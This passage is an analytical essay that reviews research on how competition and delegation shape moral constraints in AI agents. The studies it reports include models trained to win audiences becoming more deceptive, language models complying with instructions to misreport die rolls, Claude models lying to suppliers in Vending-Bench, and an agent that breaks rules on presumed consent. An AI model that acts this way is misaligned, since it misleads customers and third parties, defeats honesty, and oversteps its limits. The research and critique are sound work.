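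The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. One training method fine-tuned the model on the version that most simulated people preferred. The other also trained it to predict their comments. El and Zou then compared each trained model with the original on new material, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content.

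"Moloch's Bargain: Emergent Misalignment When LLMs Compete for Audiences" reports that sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the election task, vote share grew by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3%. Deception and disinformation increased even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful.

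The 6.3% "increase in sales" means that simulated buyers preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, instead of the 50% expected between equal models. The 14.0% rise in deception is relative to a low starting point. The full results for sales show that the two figures come from different training runs.

| Model and training method | Preferred over the original | Misleading pitches, before training | Misleading pitches, after training |
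|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

Deception can explain very little of Llama's success, unless GPT-4o missed many subtler exaggerations. In the second row, training added about 3 misleading pitches per thousand. Even if each had turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points gained. Qwen's misleading pitches increased by 40–57%, but its sales barely rose. So the training made both models somewhat less truthful, but it isn't clear that lying won customers.

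The election figures also come from two different models, with the gain in votes from Llama and the increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen. The social media figures all come from one version of Qwen, whose share of false posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama became more engaging on social media while its disinformation fell from 7.8% to as low as 5.5%. Training made the harmful behaviour more common in the other nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour that El and Zou examined.

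This competition resembles the prisoner's dilemma. A seller who trains alone wins more customers, but if two equally good rivals both train, each returns to half the market, and customers see more misleading advertisements than before. Requiring both sellers to be truthful would protect customers while doing little harm to either seller.

El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to people, who, like GPT-4o-mini, preferred the trained model's version, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But neither audience received a product. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A buyer who found the claim was false could return the case, leave a bad review or buy from someone else next time, but the training included none of these consequences.

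## Choosing what constraints to build into agents that act for people

When El and Zou trained models to win simulated customers, most became somewhat less truthful. If competition generally favours agents with fewer scruples, a developer who builds in moral constraints may lose customers to one who doesn't.

### Whether competition removes constraints

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will tend to remove moral constraints from AI agents. He says natural selection works on anything that varies, passes on its features and succeeds to different degrees, as AI agents do. Companies give their agents different instructions and copy the ones that do well. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the second agent can do everything the first can and more.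 Hendrycks therefore expects the less constrained agent to do better in general, even if it seldom uses the extra options.

Suppose an illegal shortcut would earn a company $100,000, and the fine is $1 million. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the expected fine is $50,000, so the less constrained agent takes the shortcut and gains $50,000 on average. If the chance is 20%, it obeys the law and earns as much as the constrained agent. As long as it estimates the odds correctly, the less constrained agent never does worse on average than the constrained one.

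But the calculation also assumes that everyone else treats the two agents alike. Parfit's stranded driver lost his lift because the other motorist could tell he wouldn't pay the reward he promised. Similarly, a supplier who can tell which agent would cheat may demand payment in advance or sell to someone else.

Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity and reputation can make selfish agents cooperate, but thinks these mechanisms will protect people only while people have something to offer. He points out that humans cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens. Very capable AIs might cooperate among themselves and leave us out, much as Gauthier's theory leaves out people with no bargaining power.

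He doesn't count on intelligence making AIs moral either. That would keep people safe only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, acting on them is good for humans, and AIs that know them act on them. He puts more hope in incentives, internalised norms, and institutions in which cooperators band together against exploiters.

### An AI that can only cooperate

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model what happens when other people can see an agent's constraints. Strangers meet at random and play one prisoner's dilemma. Some are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is. With the standard payoffs and a satisfaction worth 3 points, conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at 6, so they would rather cooperate with a cooperator than cheat one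 for 5.

Let *x* be the share of conditional cooperators. Without AI, if one of them expects the other conditional cooperators to cooperate, cooperating is worth 6*x* to her and defecting is worth 5*x* + (1 − *x*), so cooperating is at least as good if *x* is 1/2 or more. Below that, everyone defects and gets 1, including the people who would have liked to cooperate.

Now suppose each person chooses an AI to act for them and sees the other person's choice before acting. The "moral AI" can only cooperate, while the unconstrained AI does whatever its user wants. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI cooperates when she sees a moral AI, because she knows what it will do. If *x* is below 1/2, she defects against everyone else. The first person to adopt a moral AI therefore gets cooperation from every conditional cooperator she meets, so her expected payoff is 6*x* instead of a certain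 1. She adopts it if *x* is above 1/6.

Not all conditional cooperators adopt a moral AI. People who already have one would cooperate with a conditional cooperator anyway, so adopting one helps her only when she meets another conditional cooperator without one. Her payoff from that meeting rises from 1 to 6, but her payoff from meeting a selfish person falls from 1 to 0. When *x* is 0.4, the gains and losses balance if 70% of conditional cooperators adopt. Those who don't are then 12% of the population and selfish people are 60%, so adopting gains 0.12 × 5 = 0.6 and loses 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

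The table shows the resulting payoffs, leaving out the satisfaction.

| | Meets a moral AI (28% of meetings) | Meets a conditional cooperator without one (12%) | Meets a selfish person (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator with moral AI** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.20 |
| **Conditional cooperator without** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.56 |
| **Selfish person** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.12 |

Conditional cooperators average about 1.31 points overall, and both they and selfish people earn more than the 1 point everyone got without AI. The moral AI has created cooperation that people's private good intentions could not produce. But selfish people gain the most, because they can cheat anyone whose AI can't defect.

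### Why adoption fades

Under evolution, or imitation of successful people, a type spreads when it currently earns more than others, whether or not everyone earns more than before. Ao and Wu assume that the higher-payoff type slowly becomes more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls, and the demand for moral AI falls with it. Their formulas give the following path.

| Conditional cooperators | Share of them using moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
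|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the end, nobody uses the moral AI, and everyone defects and gets 1, as they did before it existed. But there are now fewer conditional cooperators. Without the AI, they would all have defected and earned as much as the selfish, so their share would have stayed at 40%.

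Between 16.7% and about 23%, conditional cooperators average a payoff of less than 1. They still adopt the moral AI because they value the satisfaction of cooperating, but only the selfish gain in payoffs.

Ao and Wu reach a conclusion like Hendrycks's for nearly the opposite reason. Hendrycks argues that a constraint is a handicap from the start, whereas Ao and Wu argue that people adopt the constraint because it is valuable to them, and that using it gradually reduces the number of people who want it.

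The model is useful for tracing that feedback, but it is a poor basis for forecasting. People's values change over years or generations, while the rules and reputation systems around AI agents could change much faster. In the model, partners also meet at random, but Alger and Weibull showed that moral preferences can last when individuals of the same type meet more often than they would by chance.

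### Refusing to deal, and cooperating only with cooperators

Ao and Wu then let people refuse a partner after seeing which AI the partner uses. Suppose each gets 0.5 points if either refuses. In one equilibrium, everyone adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Even selfish people adopt it, because they get 3 points from each deal if they use it and only 0.5 if others refuse them. Everyone earns the same, so selection no longer favours the selfish.

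But the original outcome is still an equilibrium too. When conditional cooperators are 40% of the population, one in six users of the unconstrained AI is a conditional cooperator who will cooperate with a moral AI. To a conditional cooperator with a moral AI, dealing with a random user of the unconstrained AI is worth 6 × 1/6, or 1 point, more than the 0.5 she gets by refusing. So she accepts, and selfish people still come out ahead.

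The right to refuse a partner can even give selfish people a new advantage. If only 10% of people are conditional cooperators, nobody adopts the moral AI in the basic model and both types earn 1. When people can refuse, in one equilibrium every conditional cooperator adopts the moral AI and deals only with other moral AIs. They average 0.75, because they turn down nine partners in ten, while selfish people average 0.95 by dealing with each other. Refusal would be more useful if people could then look for another partner, which the model doesn't allow.

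A conditional rule would protect users more directly. Suppose the moral AI cooperated only with other moral AIs and defected against everyone else, much like the program MATCH. If conditional cooperators made up 40% of the population and all adopted it, they would average 1.8, and everyone without it would get 1. Selfish people would then want it too, and once everyone had it, everyone would get 3. The disadvantage is that such an agent would also defect against decent people who use different software.

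Unconditional cooperation can also be useful. In their review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) describe models in which a few agents that always cooperate are enough to stabilise cooperation in a population, although this depends on how strongly people favour strategies that earn more. In another model, people cooperated less once they thought the artificial agents were cooperative enough. Experiments likewise find that people are keen to exploit machines and cooperate less with them than with other people. Han and colleagues warn that if rules require AI systems to cooperate with every user, exploiting these systems could become normal.

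Developers can't tell whether an agent responds to the situation or follows a fixed rule by testing it against copies of itself. Huynh and colleagues point out that a group of identical agents may behave the same way in either case. Until it meets a free rider, an agent that always cooperates looks as sensible as one that cooperates conditionally.

### Whether partners can see the constraint

A constraint that nobody else can see gives its holder the losses without the benefits. In Ao and Wu's example, if each person sees the other's AI only half the time, people don't adopt the moral AI unless more than a third of the population are conditional cooperators. When 40% are, this limited visibility reduces the share of conditional cooperators who adopt it from 70% to 33%.

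Disclosure also helps selfish people identify whom they can exploit. In this model, conditional cooperators fall to one-third of the population instead of one-sixth if the AI is hidden half the time. The risk of disclosure depends on the constraint. If I know that an agent will always cooperate, I can cheat it. Knowing that it never lies helps me much less, because an honest agent can still decline to answer, ask for payment first, or walk away.

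Disclosure also has to be hard to fake, or selfish users will imitate it, as Frank's mimics imitate an honest face. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents. It requires each agent to provide a card with details including its identity, provider, version and capabilities. The card doesn't certify what the agent will refuse to do.

A moral AI can attract users without binding them every time. If it fails to bind its user one time in ten, partners still trust it enough to cooperate, and the user can occasionally defend herself or cheat. This makes the AI slightly more attractive, so people adopt it when conditional cooperators make up as little as 15.5% of the population, compared with 16.7% when it never fails. Selection against conditional cooperators also lasts longer when the AI sometimes fails.

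### What people ask their agents to do

Real people may not choose agents as carefully as the people in Ao and Wu's model. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) had people play the game that Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models. A group that missed its target faced a 90% risk of disaster.

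When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person chose one of five simple ready-made agents to play for them, 13 of 15 groups did, and when people set their agents' rules themselves, 7 of 8 did. The owners couldn't intervene once play began. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the agents therefore worked as commitments, which stopped their owners from giving in to temptation or holding back for fear that others would. Of the 16 groups that mixed people with agents, 11 reached the target, about the same share as for people alone.

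These are small numbers. Even if delegation made no difference, the delegating groups would lead by at least this much about one time in six by chance.

Delegation also made payoffs more unequal. Someone whose agent gives 4 units in every round contributes all 40 and is left with nothing, while the owner of an agent that never gives keeps all 40 if the others reach the target. When people set the rules themselves, about 41% built agents that gave more when others gave less, and only about 10% built agents that gave more when others gave more. Making up a shortfall helps a group reach its target but rewards free riders. According to Han and colleagues, most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves, perhaps because of the unequal payoffs.

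People may cooperate more when they act through programmed agents mainly because programming makes them plan ahead. In experiments by Celso de Melo and colleagues, people behaved more fairly when they acted through a programmed agent, and having to state in advance what they would do in every situation had the same effect. Other researchers have found that people design more selfish agents for negotiation and trading.

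Delegation can also make dishonesty easier. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them the number reported, in cents, for each roll. Honest reports earned a total of 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program report them.

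| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated most when they could do so without spelling out the lie. An instruction such as "do whatever it takes", which Vending-Bench used, also lets a user cheat without spelling out the lie.

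Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for human agents and for language models. When the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied only 25–40% of the time, even though they were paid to comply. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time in the die task, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. In a second task, where under-reporting income took money from the Red Cross, the models complied about 60% of the time. All four models are old, so these percentages may not apply to current ones.

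Reminding the models that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had little effect on any of them except GPT-4, the oldest. In the die task, the other three mostly stopped cheating only when the researchers ended the user's message with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. The narrow rule worked better than a general statement of values, but to write it, someone had to foresee how the models would cheat.

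In a further study, people chose agents based on their past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Hendrycks fears this kind of selection, and visible constraints would not prevent it, because neither the experimenters nor the Red Cross could refuse to deal with a dishonest agent. Constraints can attract users when the people they protect are able to respond, but otherwise someone other than the user has to impose them.

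### Who sets the rules

AI developers already publish rules that divide control between themselves and their users. As Ao and Wu summarise them, OpenAI's Model Spec sets some rules that neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override, and lets them customise other behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also sets non-negotiable "hard constraints" and lets businesses and users adjust other behaviour. Google lets businesses that use its Gemini models choose how strictly to filter harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but always blocks certain core harms. xAI's policy emphasises user control more, within legal and safety limits.

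An agent's constraints can serve as commitments to other people only if its user can't change them. If I can privately switch off my agent's honesty before a negotiation, you can infer little about what it will do from its developer's published default. The drawback of developer control is that a business may have good reasons to want something the developer's training rules out.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, measured how far a business could move a model's recommendations by changing the prompt. Each of the 20 scenarios had one option that fitted values such as safety and honesty and another that served the business. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the model can recommend halting production or continuing to monitor. Park then added pressure, such as a looming bankruptcy, and counted how often a model that had favoured the value-based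 option switched to the one that served the business.

| Model | Scenarios where it first favoured the value-based option | Switched under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training in the developer's values | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after that training | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 2% |

The two versions of Llama differ only in their later training, so that training seems to have caused most of the rigidity. The two commercial models never switched in cases about physical safety or honesty. They differed most in cases about the welfare of third parties, where GPT-5 mini switched 78% of the time and Claude 11%.

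Park sees this as a problem of authority, because managers remain responsible for decisions whose limits an outside company has set. For example, if the law requires a hospital to allocate scarce treatment on clinical criteria, its model might treat the required choice as discrimination and refuse to recommend it. The same rigidity is useful to anyone dealing with the business, since they can rely on the agent to keep its standards when its owner is short of money. How useful it is depends on whether the agent stays as rigid outside short questions with two possible answers. Several Claude models lied to suppliers during the long Vending-Bench runs.

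This suggests giving developers control over conduct that harms outsiders and letting users set goals and trade-offs that mainly affect themselves. That line is hard to draw in the food factory, because delaying a halt in production saves the owner money but puts customers at risk.

### When to follow a rule and when to reason about agreement

Developers also have to decide whether a constraint should be a fixed rule or one consideration among others. A fixed rule, unlike a penalty in the agent's reward, holds however much the agent would gain by breaking it. But the rule may produce a bad result in a case its author didn't foresee.

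Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose an agent that follows rules in ordinary cases and reasons about agreement in unusual or important ones. Contractualism is the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would accept under fair conditions. Getting real agreement every time is too slow, so the agent approximates it. It takes the least effort to follow an existing rule, which Levine and colleagues treat as the stored result of earlier bargaining. It takes more effort to simulate the bargain the affected parties would strike now. The agent can also ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, as Roemer's cooperators do.

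In their formal version, the agent scores a plan by multiplying together what each person gains compared with having no agreement. A plan that gives two people gains of 4 each scores 16, so it is better than one that gives them 7 and 2, which scores 14 despite its higher total. The agent then chooses the method of finding a plan that has the highest expected score after subtracting the effort it takes. Suppose following a rule takes 1 unit of effort and simulating a bargain takes 4. In a routine case where both methods lead to a plan scoring 10, the agent follows the rule, for a net score of 9 rather than 6. If bargaining would instead find a plan scoring 16, the agent simulates the bargain, for a net score of 12 rather than 9.

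This agent would refuse to join a cartel if it counted the customers among them, because the score covers everyone affected. Ao and Wu's moral AI would keep prices high because it can only cooperate with the other seller.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea by giving four models 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent needs a protected file belonging to a research collaborator who can't be reached. They counted keeping the rule as the right answer in the 120 easy cases, while in the 120 hard cases, breaking it would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a bargain were almost always right but produced the most text. Models told to first choose a method fell in between on accuracy and length, and this prompt helped the smallest model most.

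The results show that models can follow the procedure, but the results are weak evidence that the procedure leads to good decisions. Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and decided the right answers by asking what would bring mutual benefit, which is also what they told models to look for in the bargaining prompt. In the hard cases, they presumed that the absent person would agree, so the test can't measure how often a model would wrongly presume consent.

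Presumed consent is the main danger. An agent working for one side has a reason to conclude that the other side wouldn't mind, and the other side can't correct it if they're absent. Levine and colleagues' example of a New Year's Eve party is much safer because the agreement is real and the agent can check it. A town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours have been invited to the party and have agreed to it, so an exception harms nobody. When an agent has only simulated the other side's agreement, it could reasonably make an exception only if the damage would be small and reversible, and should otherwise ask.

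The formula also has technical problems. Multiplying gains gives a positive score when two people both lose, since −2 times −3 is 6, so the agent has to rule out such arrangements before it compares scores. Subtracting the effort of thinking makes the result depend on the units. If we measure the same gains in units a tenth as large, the product for two people becomes a hundred times larger but the amount subtracted stays the same, so the agent chooses the method that takes more thinking far more often. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to state the idea, so another formula may avoid these problems.

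An agent that makes exceptions is also harder for others to trust. A partner can rely on "never opens protected files" more easily than on "never opens them unless it concludes that you would agree". Ao and Wu's result for imperfect enforcement suggests that a commitment can survive rare exceptions. With the standard payoffs, this holds only if the moral AI escapes its rule in fewer than a third of dealings, and partners must know roughly how often it does.
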